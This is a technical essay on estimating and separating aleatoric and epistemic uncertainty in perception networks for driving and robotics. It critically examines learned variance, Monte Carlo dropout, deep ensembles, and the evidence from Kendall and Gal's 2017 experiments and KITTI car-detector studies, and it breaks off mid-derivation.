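# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in perception networks

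## Two kinds of uncertainty and how a network estimates them

A perception network is a neural network that turns raw sensor data, such as a camera image or the points from a laser scanner, into a description of what is there. Cars, robots and medical scanners use these networks for several tasks. Image classification gives a whole image one label from a fixed list. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road or pavement. Object detection draws a labelled box around each object in a scene, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. Depth estimation gives every pixel a distance from the camera. Statisticians use different formulas for predicting categories, such as labels (classification), and continuous values, such as distances (regression). A box detector needs both, because the label is a category and the positions of the box's edges are numbers.

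In their ordinary form, these networks give little indication of when to distrust them. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns raw scores (logits) into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers look like confidence, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against reading them that way, because a network can give a score of almost 1 to an input far from its training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that a strong classifier of the time got wrong, one as "typewriter keyboard" with a score of 83% and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. An ordinary depth network outputs only a distance, with no such score.

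*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) opens with the first death in a car with assisted driving, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal argued that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that output.

### Chance and ignorance

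Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty we attribute to chance or to information missing from the data. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty we attribute to the model's own lack of knowledge. More training data is usually thought to reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two examples. Before a coin toss, even the best model can offer only probabilities. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but a dictionary would remove the doubt.

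*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of both kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when a distant object returns only a few points to the lidar, the laser scanner that measures distance by reflected light, because those points may fit a cyclist as well as a signpost. Epistemic uncertainty arises when an object is rare in the training data. A network trained on European streets can be uncertain about a motorized tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe, even when it is ten metres ahead in full daylight.

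Aleatoric uncertainty is broader than sensor noise, although many authors use the two terms almost interchangeably. Kendall and Gal mention a depth network that faces a featureless wall. The camera works perfectly and the image may contain hardly any noise, but it lacks the texture and converging lines a network could use to work out the distance. A pedestrian behind a parked van is a similar case, because the information never reached the lens. Researchers disagree about where the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty runs, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division a modelling convention.

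### Why anyone wants two numbers

The source of a machine's uncertainty matters when the machine, or the people who run it, can decline to decide, wait, or gather more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source may not matter if the machine must always answer.

More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty if it is the right kind of data. Labelling images is expensive, so engineers often use active learning, which means choosing the images a network will learn most from. Total uncertainty is a poor guide for this choice because it is also high for images too blurred for the network to learn from. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues in which labelling examples with high epistemic estimates worked better than choosing examples at random or by overall entropy, while adding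 examples with high aleatoric estimates did not help.

A better view will show what stands behind the van, but more training images will not. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) contrast an unfamiliar but clearly visible object, which one might pass to a human or a better model, with an object that is missing from the picture. Asking a human about the missing object wastes time, and the sensible step is to take a new picture. A moving car cannot always get one in time, and then it has to act cautiously, for instance by braking.

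A robotics experiment suggests that correctly identifying the type of uncertainty can improve performance. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) added noise to a simulated robot arm's sensors and changed its physics at the same time. Their controller cleaned up the observation when the aleatoric signal was high and softened the arm's movements by 30% when the epistemic signal was high. It completed 80.4% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for a controller that applied both remedies whenever either signal was high and 44.6% for one that applied neither. When only the physics changed, applying both remedies did worse than applying neither in every condition tested.

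These figures warrant caution, partly because the clean-up step used the simulator's noise-free state, which no real robot has. The two signals were also custom-built. One measured how far the sensor readings were from their normal range, and the other measured how badly a learned model predicted the arm's next movement. The experiment is therefore evidence that telling the causes apart is useful, but it doesn't show whether the estimates that perception networks usually output can do so.

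### The common reading

A network can output two numbers, called an aleatoric estimate and an epistemic estimate. The names don't guarantee that the numbers measure those uncertainties, but people commonly interpret them that way. Under this interpretation, the aleatoric estimate captures sensor noise, and the epistemic estimate flags dataset shift, a difference between the data the network learned from and the data it receives in use.

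Kendall and Gal set out the standard reading of the two uncertainties. They described aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, wrote that safety-critical systems need epistemic uncertainty to detect situations the model has never seen, and supported this with experiments on depth and segmentation. Later papers keep this reading. *OCCUQ* (2025), on predicting which parts of the space around a car are occupied, describes epistemic uncertainty as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs and aleatoric uncertainty as a measure of noise in the data. *UECP* (2026), on vehicles that pool their sensor data, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to sensor noise, measurement error and a variable environment, and epistemic uncertainty to limited data and gaps in coverage. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (August 2026)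 describes epistemic uncertainty as a possible signal under distribution shift, and aleatoric uncertainty as something that can be estimated from a single run of the network.

*OCCUQ* says that the two kinds of uncertainty are inseparable in many cases, and Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, note that not all disciplines agree on the division. Still, this reading makes a definite prediction. The epistemic estimate must rise on an unfamiliar street and stay roughly constant when fog covers a familiar one, while the aleatoric estimate must rise in the fog and stay roughly constant on the unfamiliar street. Otherwise, a driver-assistance system cannot tell from a high estimate which remedy to choose.

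### Learned variance

The usual aleatoric estimate for a regression task is a learned variance. An ordinary depth network outputs one number per pixel, the predicted distance $\mu$, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) so as to shrink the squared gap between $\mu$ and the measured distance $y$. To obtain a learned variance, engineers add another output, $\sigma^2$, and train with a different penalty, or loss:

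$$L=\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ assigns to the true distance. A large $\sigma^2$ shrinks the fraction, so a bad prediction adds less to the loss when the network also outputs a large variance. The logarithmic term grows with $\sigma^2$, which stops the network from outputting a huge variance everywhere.

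Suppose a prediction is off by 2 metres. With $\sigma^2=1$ the loss is 2. With $\sigma^2=4$ it falls to 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193, and with $\sigma^2=16$ it rises to 1.511. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. Over many similar pixels, the variance output therefore tends towards their average squared error. Kendall and Gal point out that nobody has to label the noise, because the network learns the variance from the same distances it learns to predict. They have the network output the logarithm of the variance to avoid division by zero.

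The formula has no term specific to the sensor, so the learned variance grows wherever errors stay large during training, whether because the lidar reference is noisy, the label is wrong, the pixel sits on the edge of an object, or the network fits that part of the scene badly. A bad fit can reinforce itself, because a pixel's influence on the predicted distance during training is proportional to its error divided by $\sigma^2$, and so shrinks as the variance grows. Kendall and Gal welcomed this effect because it makes a network less sensitive to bad labels. Gillis and Trappenberg describe how it also makes training neglect the regions that the network fits poorly, which researchers have had to correct by reweighting the loss. A high learned variance may therefore reflect incomplete learning rather than noise. On an input unlike any in the training set, both $\sigma^2$ and $\mu$ are extrapolations.

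The main advantage of this method is that it takes little computation, since a single run of the network yields both the distance and the variance. In classification, the softmax probabilities can serve the same purpose without an extra output, because a spread over several labels already indicates uncertainty about the label. Kendall and Gal also proposed a closer analogue, in which the network outputs a variance for each logit. A program then draws noisy copies of the logits and averages their softmax results to get the prediction.

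### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more than one set of weights. Many settings of the weights fit a finite training set about equally well. These settings should give nearly the same output where data is plentiful but may disagree where it is scarce, so their disagreement can be used to measure the uncertainty left by limited data. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners use substitutes that require less computation.

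Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on. The network processes the same image many times, with a new random selection of units off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, so each run uses something like a draw from the posterior.

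One of their demonstrations used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and had them predict values far beyond it. With dropout off, the network gave a senseless value and no sign that it was unreliable. With dropout on, the value was still senseless, but repeated runs disagreed widely. At best, an epistemic estimate can warn that a prediction is unreliable, as it did here, without improving the prediction.

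Feng and colleagues say that 10 to 50 runs are usual, which they consider too slow for a car that has to react in real time. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested doing the runs in parallel so that they take no extra time, but Kendall and Gal found that their graphics processor often had too little memory for this, and that 50 runs then took about 50 times as long as one. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the runs all use similar variants of a single trained network, so their outputs tend to differ too little, especially far from the training data. They also note that the engineer chooses what share of units to switch off, which directly changes the size of the estimate.

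A deep ensemble avoids the resemblance by training several networks separately. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used five networks by default, each with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the training examples. Every network trained on the full training set. The traditional alternative trains each member on a random resample, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and in their tests it made results worse. Each member outputs a mean and a learned variance for regression, or a list of probabilities for classification. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of its members' predictions.

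Random initialization is enough to make the networks in an ensemble differ because the training loss has many minima. Separately trained networks settle in different minima, whereas the runs of Monte Carlo dropout stay close to a single one. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this explanation to Fort and colleagues. They consider deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that their lead narrows once each member is well calibrated on its own. Five networks need five times as much computation and storage as one.

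### From many outputs to two estimates

With several means and several variances in hand, the regression split is simple arithmetic. Write $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ for the outputs of network $m$ (or of run $m$, with dropout), $M$ for their number and $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means. Then

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}$$

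The aleatoric estimate is the mean of the predicted variances, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the predicted means. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derive this decomposition from the law of total variance in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017).

In an invented example, five networks estimate the distance to a car in fog as 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric estimate is 4 and the epistemic estimate is 0.4. For an unfamiliar vehicle on a clear day, the same networks output 14, 18, 20, 22 and 26 metres, each with a variance of 1. The aleatoric estimate is now 1 and the epistemic estimate is 16. Real networks may or may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty this clearly.

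Categories have no variance in this sense, so classification uses entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads over its options. For probabilities $p_c$ it is $H[p]=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. The entropy split is

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}$$

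where $p_m$ is the list of probabilities from network $m$. One averages the predictions and takes the entropy, which gives the total uncertainty. One takes the entropy of each prediction separately and averages those, which gives the aleatoric estimate. Whatever is left over, $I$, is the epistemic estimate. Its technical name is mutual information, and it is 0 when all the networks output the same probabilities.

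Take two networks and two classes, "car" and "not a car". The table gives the results in nats for three pairs of outputs.

| Probability of "car", network A | Probability of "car", network B | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the total uncertainty is always ln 2, or 0.693. When both networks output 0.5, their predictions are identical, and the split counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. When they output 0.9 and 0.1, each prediction is fairly confident, but the two favor opposite outcomes. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, which is the aleatoric estimate, and the remaining 0.368 is the epistemic estimate.

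In the last row, network A leans towards a car and network B leans against it, yet the epistemic estimate is close to zero. Gillis and Trappenberg cite this as a known defect, which Wimmer and colleagues pointed out in 2023. When the networks' predictions differ but each spreads its probability widely, the mutual information is small. The two estimates also limit each other, because their sum can't exceed $\ln C$ for $C$ classes. As de Jong and colleagues note, an input with the highest possible aleatoric estimate must therefore have an epistemic estimate of exactly zero, however high its true epistemic uncertainty.

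Mutual information is still a justified measure for active learning. Depeweg and colleagues showed that it equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights after learning the true answer for an input, which is what active learning requires. They tested it on small artificial problems, using networks with two layers of 20 units. In one problem, the noise varied across the input space and the 750 data points clustered in three regions. The epistemic estimate was high in the gaps between clusters, where new data would be most informative, while the total uncertainty was not a usable guide. Choosing new data by the epistemic estimate instead of the total gave better predictions on two of three problems (a test log-likelihood, where higher is better, of −1.79 against −1.92, and of 1.18 against 0.57) and about the same on the third. The formulas can therefore work as intended, but these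 problems had only a few input dimensions, whereas a camera image has hundreds of thousands.

### How researchers score the estimates

Datasets include true labels and distances but rarely true uncertainties, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pointed out, so researchers have to use stand-ins. For epistemic uncertainty, they usually use a deliberate dataset shift, such as corrupted images or pictures from another source. For aleatoric uncertainty, they often use annotator disagreement, the spread of labels that several people give to the same image. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh use both in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024).

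The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image comes from the shifted set. It is the probability that a random positive case (a shifted image) scores higher than a random negative one (an ordinary image). A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Rank correlation suits quantities that vary by degree. It compares how two scores order the same images, and ranges from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for opposite orders. Mucsányi and colleagues note that it cannot reach 1 when one of the scores is annotator disagreement, because many images have the same disagreement score.

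Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Feng and colleagues explain that if a detector gives many objects a 0.8 probability of being cars, about 80% of them should be cars. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual frequency, weighted by group size. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a network that ignores the image and always outputs the overall share of each class can be perfectly calibrated but useless. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the result depends on how the predictions are grouped, and that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift. For a classifier, calibration also concerns only the averaged prediction. All three rows of the table above have the same average, so a calibration test would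 not distinguish them, regardless of which of the two uncertainty estimates was larger.

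## The 2017 depth and segmentation experiments behind the common reading

Much of the evidence for the common reading comes from one set of experiments by Kendall and Gal. The two categories and the basic methods for estimating each already existed. According to a reviewer for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, the paper's novelty was a method that handled both at once. The networks are long out of date, but later authors still repeat the conclusions, so it matters how well the figures support them.

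### Networks and datasets

The main network was a DenseNet, in which layers receive the outputs of several earlier layers, not only the previous one. It had 103 layers and 9.4 million weights, which was small even for 2017. An extra network output gave the aleatoric estimate, and 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout gave the epistemic estimate.

For depth, Kendall and Gal penalized the absolute error instead of the squared error because this usually gave better predictions. The loss for a pixel is then $|y-\mu|/\sigma^2+\ln\sigma^2$, which is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the absolute error. Their "aleatoric variance" therefore tends towards an average error in metres, while the epistemic variance is in square metres. One can track how each number changes, but comparing their sizes makes little sense.

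The experiments used three datasets. CamVid has 367 training images and 233 test images of streets by day and at dusk, labelled with 11 classes. Make3D has 400 training images and 134 test images of outdoor scenes, with distances measured by a laser scanner. NYUv2 covers 464 indoor scenes and has both distances and class labels.

Adding the uncertainty estimates changed accuracy only slightly. The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap as a percentage of the area they cover together. On CamVid, IoU was 67.1 for the plain network, 67.4 with the aleatoric part, 67.2 with the epistemic part and 67.5 with both. On Make3D, adding both parts cut the relative depth error from 0.167 to 0.149 but raised the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, from 3.92 to 4.08 metres. These comparisons measure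 prediction accuracy, which the extra loss term could improve even if the aleatoric estimate measured something other than noise.

### Less data, then different data

Kendall and Gal tested this reading in two ways. They first trained networks on a quarter, half and all of a dataset and compared the uncertainty estimates on that dataset's test images. They then tested the quarter-data and full-data networks, which were trained only on outdoor scenes, on the indoor images of NYUv2. Each estimate below is an average over all pixels in the test set.

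| Depth: training data | Test data | Root-mean-square error (m) | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |

| Segmentation: training data | Test data | IoU | Aleatoric estimate (entropy) | Epistemic estimate (logit variance, thousandths) |
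|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | not given | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | not given | 0.264 | 11.8 |

With more training data, the epistemic estimate fell at every step, by 64% in total for depth and 31% for segmentation. The aleatoric estimate hardly changed for depth. For segmentation, it rose by almost half between the first two rows and then fell back. Kendall and Gal describe the aleatoric estimate as relatively constant, which is fair in that it has no trend. But a jump that large suggests that the estimate varies a good deal between training runs, and if so, the smaller differences in these tables mean little.

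The aleatoric estimate may stay flat as the training set grows because it measures sensor noise, but there is another possible explanation. The network learns the variance from its errors on the training images, so the estimate stays the same if the network fits 100 images about as closely as 400, even while errors on new images fall from 5.76 to 3.87 metres.

The change of dataset affected the two tests differently. In the depth test, the epistemic estimate rose by a factor of 1.9 for the network trained on a quarter of the data and 1.8 for the one trained on all of it, while the aleatoric estimate fell by 23% and 5%. This is close to what the common reading predicts. In the segmentation test, the epistemic estimate rose by factors of 5.6 and 8.7, but the aleatoric estimate also more than doubled both times. Kendall and Gal nevertheless concluded that "aleatoric uncertainty does not increase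 for out-of-data examples", a general claim that their segmentation results contradict. A NIPS reviewer noticed the discrepancy and asked for an explanation, but the later version of the paper has the same figures and conclusion.

On the rooms, the aleatoric estimate is an extrapolation and could have been high or low. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that aleatoric uncertainty may well be high in regions without training data, but that there are no observations from which to estimate it. The data therefore can't show whether the rooms really were more ambiguous, though one could defend the estimate on the grounds that a sofa belongs to none of the street classes, so perhaps a network should spread its probability over several of them.

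Later work on depth supports this. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022), depth networks trained on NYUv2 learned a spread that was nominally an aleatoric estimate but helped separate familiar from unfamiliar images. In the paper's simpler experiments, the spread tended to be much larger than the true noise where epistemic uncertainty was very high. The steady aleatoric estimate in the 2017 depth test is therefore not a general property of depth networks.

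The depth figures also show why an epistemic estimate has to be judged against the same network's values on familiar data. The network trained on a quarter of Make3D averaged 7.73 on familiar scenes, while the one trained on the full dataset averaged 4.87 on unfamiliar rooms. Going by these averages, a warning threshold of 6 would flag the first network's ordinary images and miss the second's unfamiliar ones.

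### Edges, distance and reflections

Kendall and Gal also published maps of the two estimates for individual images. In the maps for the depth task, the aleatoric estimate was high for distant points, reflective surfaces and occlusion boundaries, where a near object hides part of a farther one. In the street images, it was high along the outlines of objects, which Kendall and Gal attributed in their submitted manuscript to noisy labels there. The epistemic estimate was high on a footpath that the network had failed to segment and, in indoor depth images, on people, who were rare in the training set.

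These examples are plausible, because a mirror's image shows other objects instead of its own surface, and a person tracing an outline by hand will misplace some pixels. But Kendall and Gal note that depth networks also commonly fail on distant objects, reflections and occlusion boundaries, so the maps cannot be used to tell missing information from a poor fit. Both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates also rose with distance. Make3D has no labels beyond 70 metres, so the network never learned what to output there, and those regions dominate its epistemic maps.

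Another result in the paper is evidence against treating the two uncertainties as separate signals. Kendall and Gal trained some networks to estimate only one of the two, ranked the pixels by that estimate and discarded the most uncertain ones. The remaining predictions were more accurate with either estimate, so both were useful for finding errors. But the curves showing how accuracy changed as pixels were discarded were very similar for the two estimates. Kendall and Gal inferred that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate partly compensates for the missing one. Later authors use the term entanglement when an estimate meant for one kind of uncertainty also responds to the other.

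### Can data explain epistemic uncertainty away?

Kendall and Gal argued that epistemic uncertainty is "mostly explained away" with the large datasets common in computer vision, so modeling aleatoric uncertainty is most effective. This practical conclusion became as influential as the definitions. They made an exception for safety-critical systems and for small datasets. Their conference poster adds that a more precise sensor can explain away aleatoric uncertainty, so aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given sensor.

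Kendall and Gal based part of their argument on accuracy. On CamVid, modeling aleatoric uncertainty added 0.3 points and modeling epistemic uncertainty added only 0.1, which they took as a sign that little epistemic uncertainty was left in "this large data setting", although the training set had only 367 images. The 0.2-point gap between the two gains is also no larger than the difference between their version of the plain DenseNet and the original. And a small gain in accuracy is weak evidence of small uncertainty, because averaging 50 runs can leave the predicted labels almost unchanged even when the runs disagree.

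The falling epistemic estimates are better evidence, but they only support the claim that epistemic uncertainty was reduced, rather than explained away. Quadrupling the street data lowered the segmentation estimate by less than a third. An average over pixels is also a poor measure of uncertainty about rare objects, as the same NIPS reviewer objected, because a network can see thousands of roads and still have few examples of another class. People are one such rare class in the indoor depth images.

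In the depth experiments, training on all of Make3D instead of a quarter of it cut the epistemic estimate on NYUv2 from 15.0 to 4.87, a slightly larger proportional drop than on Make3D itself, although the added images showed no rooms. This seems to conflict with Kendall and Gal's statement that more training data does not explain away the uncertainty on unfamiliar data. The network may have learned something about depth that carries over to rooms, or its runs may have produced similar but wrong distances. Without an error figure for NYUv2, there is no way to tell which. In segmentation, the estimate on NYUv2 rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8.

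Later experiments made the link between data and the epistemic estimate look less dependable. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adding data lowered the epistemic estimate above about 1,000 training images, as expected, but raised it below that. A network trained on very little data can therefore have a low epistemic estimate when a warning would be most useful.

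Network size also affects epistemic uncertainty. In theory, a larger network should have more of it, because it can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, found the opposite for deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a third method. They prove that with exact Bayesian inference, mutual information falls on average as data arrives, so they blame the approximations rather than mutual information itself. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble that averages its members internally. Several such networks would then make similar predictions, and could do so even without enough data.

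Disagreement also has sources other than missing data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, across several tasks, randomness in the training procedure contributed more to disagreement than the sample of training data.

### The objection to the evaluation

In *VALUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) credit Kendall and Gal with testing the epistemic estimate on an explicit dataset shift, which several later studies failed to do. They criticize how the test was scored, the measure it used and the lack of multiple annotators.

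Kendall and Gal compared the average uncertainty estimate on one dataset with the average on another. Kahl and colleagues argue that the comparison should have used AUROC, which measures how well the estimate separates familiar from shifted images. The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose that every familiar image scores 3, while nine shifted images score 2 and a tenth scores 32. The shifted average is higher, at 5, but a shifted image outranks a familiar one only a tenth of the time, so the AUROC is 0.1. Conversely, when Kirsch widened networks trained on handwritten digits, the gap between the average estimates for digits and pictures of clothing shrank, but the AUROC improved slightly.

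This objection applies to both tables. For segmentation, an average 8.7 times as high makes good separation likely but doesn't prove it. For depth, the factor of 1.8 is compatible with almost any AUROC. The shift was also so extreme that a much simpler program could probably tell a street from a bedroom, so success here would be weak evidence of success in a new city or on a wet road.

The complaint about the measure is weaker. Kahl and colleagues write that Kendall and Gal used predictive entropy, which is the total uncertainty, as their epistemic estimate. Kendall and Gal do introduce it that way when explaining the method, but their segmentation table gives the variance of the logits across the dropout runs, which measures disagreement, and their depth table gives a variance too. So the rise on unfamiliar images isn't just a rise in total uncertainty. Logit variance is also flawed, because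 adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so runs can differ in their logits while making identical predictions.

CamVid has one label per pixel, so nobody can use its labels to check whether the bright outlines in the aleatoric maps mark places where annotators would disagree or merely places where the network makes mistakes. Kahl and colleagues ask for test images labeled by several people, and for a direct comparison of their disagreement with the aleatoric map. The depth experiments would have needed a different reference, such as repeated laser scans of the same scene, to show how much the measured distances vary.

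## Lidar and camera car detectors: what the noise estimate follows

The depth and segmentation experiments had no record of how hard each case was for the sensor, but car detection data provides a partial one. KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with cameras and a lidar, gives the position of every labelled car and a grade for how much of it is hidden. An aleatoric estimate that measures missing information should rise with distance and occlusion. An epistemic estimate should depend on neither, provided the training set has plenty of distant and half-hidden cars.

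### A lidar detector on KITTI

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) ran an early version of this test in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*. Their detector takes an overhead map of the lidar points, divided into 10-centimetre cells. The network proposes regions that may contain a vehicle, then predicts a vehicle probability and a 3D box for each region, with the box given as the coordinates of its eight corners. An extra output layer gives a learned variance for each of the 24 coordinates, and the sum of these variances is the aleatoric estimate for the box. For the epistemic estimate, they applied Monte Carlo dropout to the last layers, with 40 runs and half of the units off, and summed the coordinates' variances across the runs. They trained on 9,918 frames from 29 drives and tested on 2,010 frames from six others.

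They measured the link with distance by the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The correlation with distance was 0.537 for the aleatoric estimate and −0.029, practically zero, for the epistemic estimate. They attribute the aleatoric result to distant vehicles returning fewer lidar points, which makes their boxes harder to place. The epistemic estimate was related to accuracy instead, falling as the predicted boxes overlapped the true ones better, while the aleatoric estimate showed little relation to overlap.

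This appears to be the separation expected under the common reading, but a correlation of 0.537 means that a linear relationship with distance accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the aleatoric estimate. The sample also excludes the hardest cases, because a car that the network missed has no box and therefore no variance. The aleatoric estimate's weak relation to accuracy is odd, since training pushes a learned variance towards the squared error.

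There is less evidence on occlusion. In two example scenes, Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer separately summed the variances of the corners facing the lidar and those on the hidden side, and the hidden side had the larger sum for every vehicle shown. They write that the pattern is consistent, but they give no average over the test set. These cases also mostly concern a car's own far side, which is always out of view, so they are weaker evidence about a car behind a van.

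Their claim that unusual objects raise the epistemic estimate also rests on examples. Vans, trucks and "ghost" objects (detections where there was no vehicle) often had high values. The explanation is plausible for vans and trucks, because the training set had few of them. It is close to circular for ghosts, because no training label marks a ghost as a vehicle, yet the fence or bush mistaken for one may be familiar as background. A high value for a ghost therefore shows only that the estimate rises on some mistakes.

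The study lists two epistemic measures for the vehicle label, mutual information and the entropy of the averaged prediction. The second is the total uncertainty, so it is also high when every run is undecided. The two measures behaved alike when the detections were sorted by overlap, so sorting them this way does not separate disagreement between runs from indecision within each run.

### The same cars seen by camera and lidar

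The review of probabilistic detectors by Feng and colleagues, a partly different team, has a more informative comparison. They matched KITTI cars found by a camera detector with a lidar network's detections, then correlated each detector's aleatoric estimates with distance and occlusion. KITTI grades occlusion as 0 for fully visible, 1 for partly hidden and 2 for largely hidden.

| Detector | Aleatoric estimate | Correlation with distance | Correlation with occlusion |
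|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Box (learned variance) | 0.090 | 0.485 |
| Camera | Label (entropy) | 0.223 | 0.147 |
| Lidar | Box (learned variance) | 0.551 | 0.126 |
| Lidar | Label (entropy) | 0.510 | 0.158 |

The noise estimates for boxes follow nearly opposite patterns in lidar and camera detectors. Feng and colleagues explain that lidar points become sparser with distance, while a camera image doesn't directly contain depth. Objects in a camera image often cover one another, which makes their edges hard to locate, but Feng and colleagues consider this much less of a problem in a lidar map drawn from above.

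Missing information explains the aleatoric estimates in the table much better than sensor noise does. Where a van overlaps the car behind it, the camera's pixels are no noisier, but part of the car is hidden. If an engineer used a high aleatoric estimate to trigger a "clean the lens" warning, the warning would come on whenever traffic was dense. Missing information also explains why the same car can have a high estimate from one sensor and a low one from the other.

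Even so, the two detectors in the table differ in more than their sensors. The camera detector predicts a 2D box in the image, where distance in metres hardly matters, while the lidar detector has to place a box on the ground. The variance of a camera network that output 3D boxes would probably grow with distance. Feng and colleagues limit their conclusion to front-view images and lidar maps from above. The camera detector also appears to be the one they trained on BDD100K, another driving dataset, so KITTI would have been new to it.

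Feng and colleagues divided each total variance by the length of the box's diagonal to make large and small boxes comparable, and the 0.090 may depend partly on this choice. If a camera detector's typical error is a fixed percentage of a car's size in the image, its variance is proportional to the square of that size. Dividing by the diagonal removes only one of the two factors of size, so the result would still fall with distance and could hide a rise in relative error.

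A correlation between predicted variance and occlusion could come from either missing information or a poor fit, as with the 2017 depth maps. If the training data contains few half-hidden cars, adding more might lower the variance. Some later experiments use a cleaner test, hiding part of an image while leaving the rest unchanged.

### Why a learned variance absorbs model error

The loss itself shows how a poor fit gets into the estimate. Take many cars with inputs so similar that the network gives all of them the same predicted position $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$. Let $f$ be the true position and let each label be $y=f+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Averaged over these cars, the loss from the first section is

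$$\bar L=\frac{R}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2,\qquad R=\mathrm{E}\big[(y-\mu)^2\big]$$

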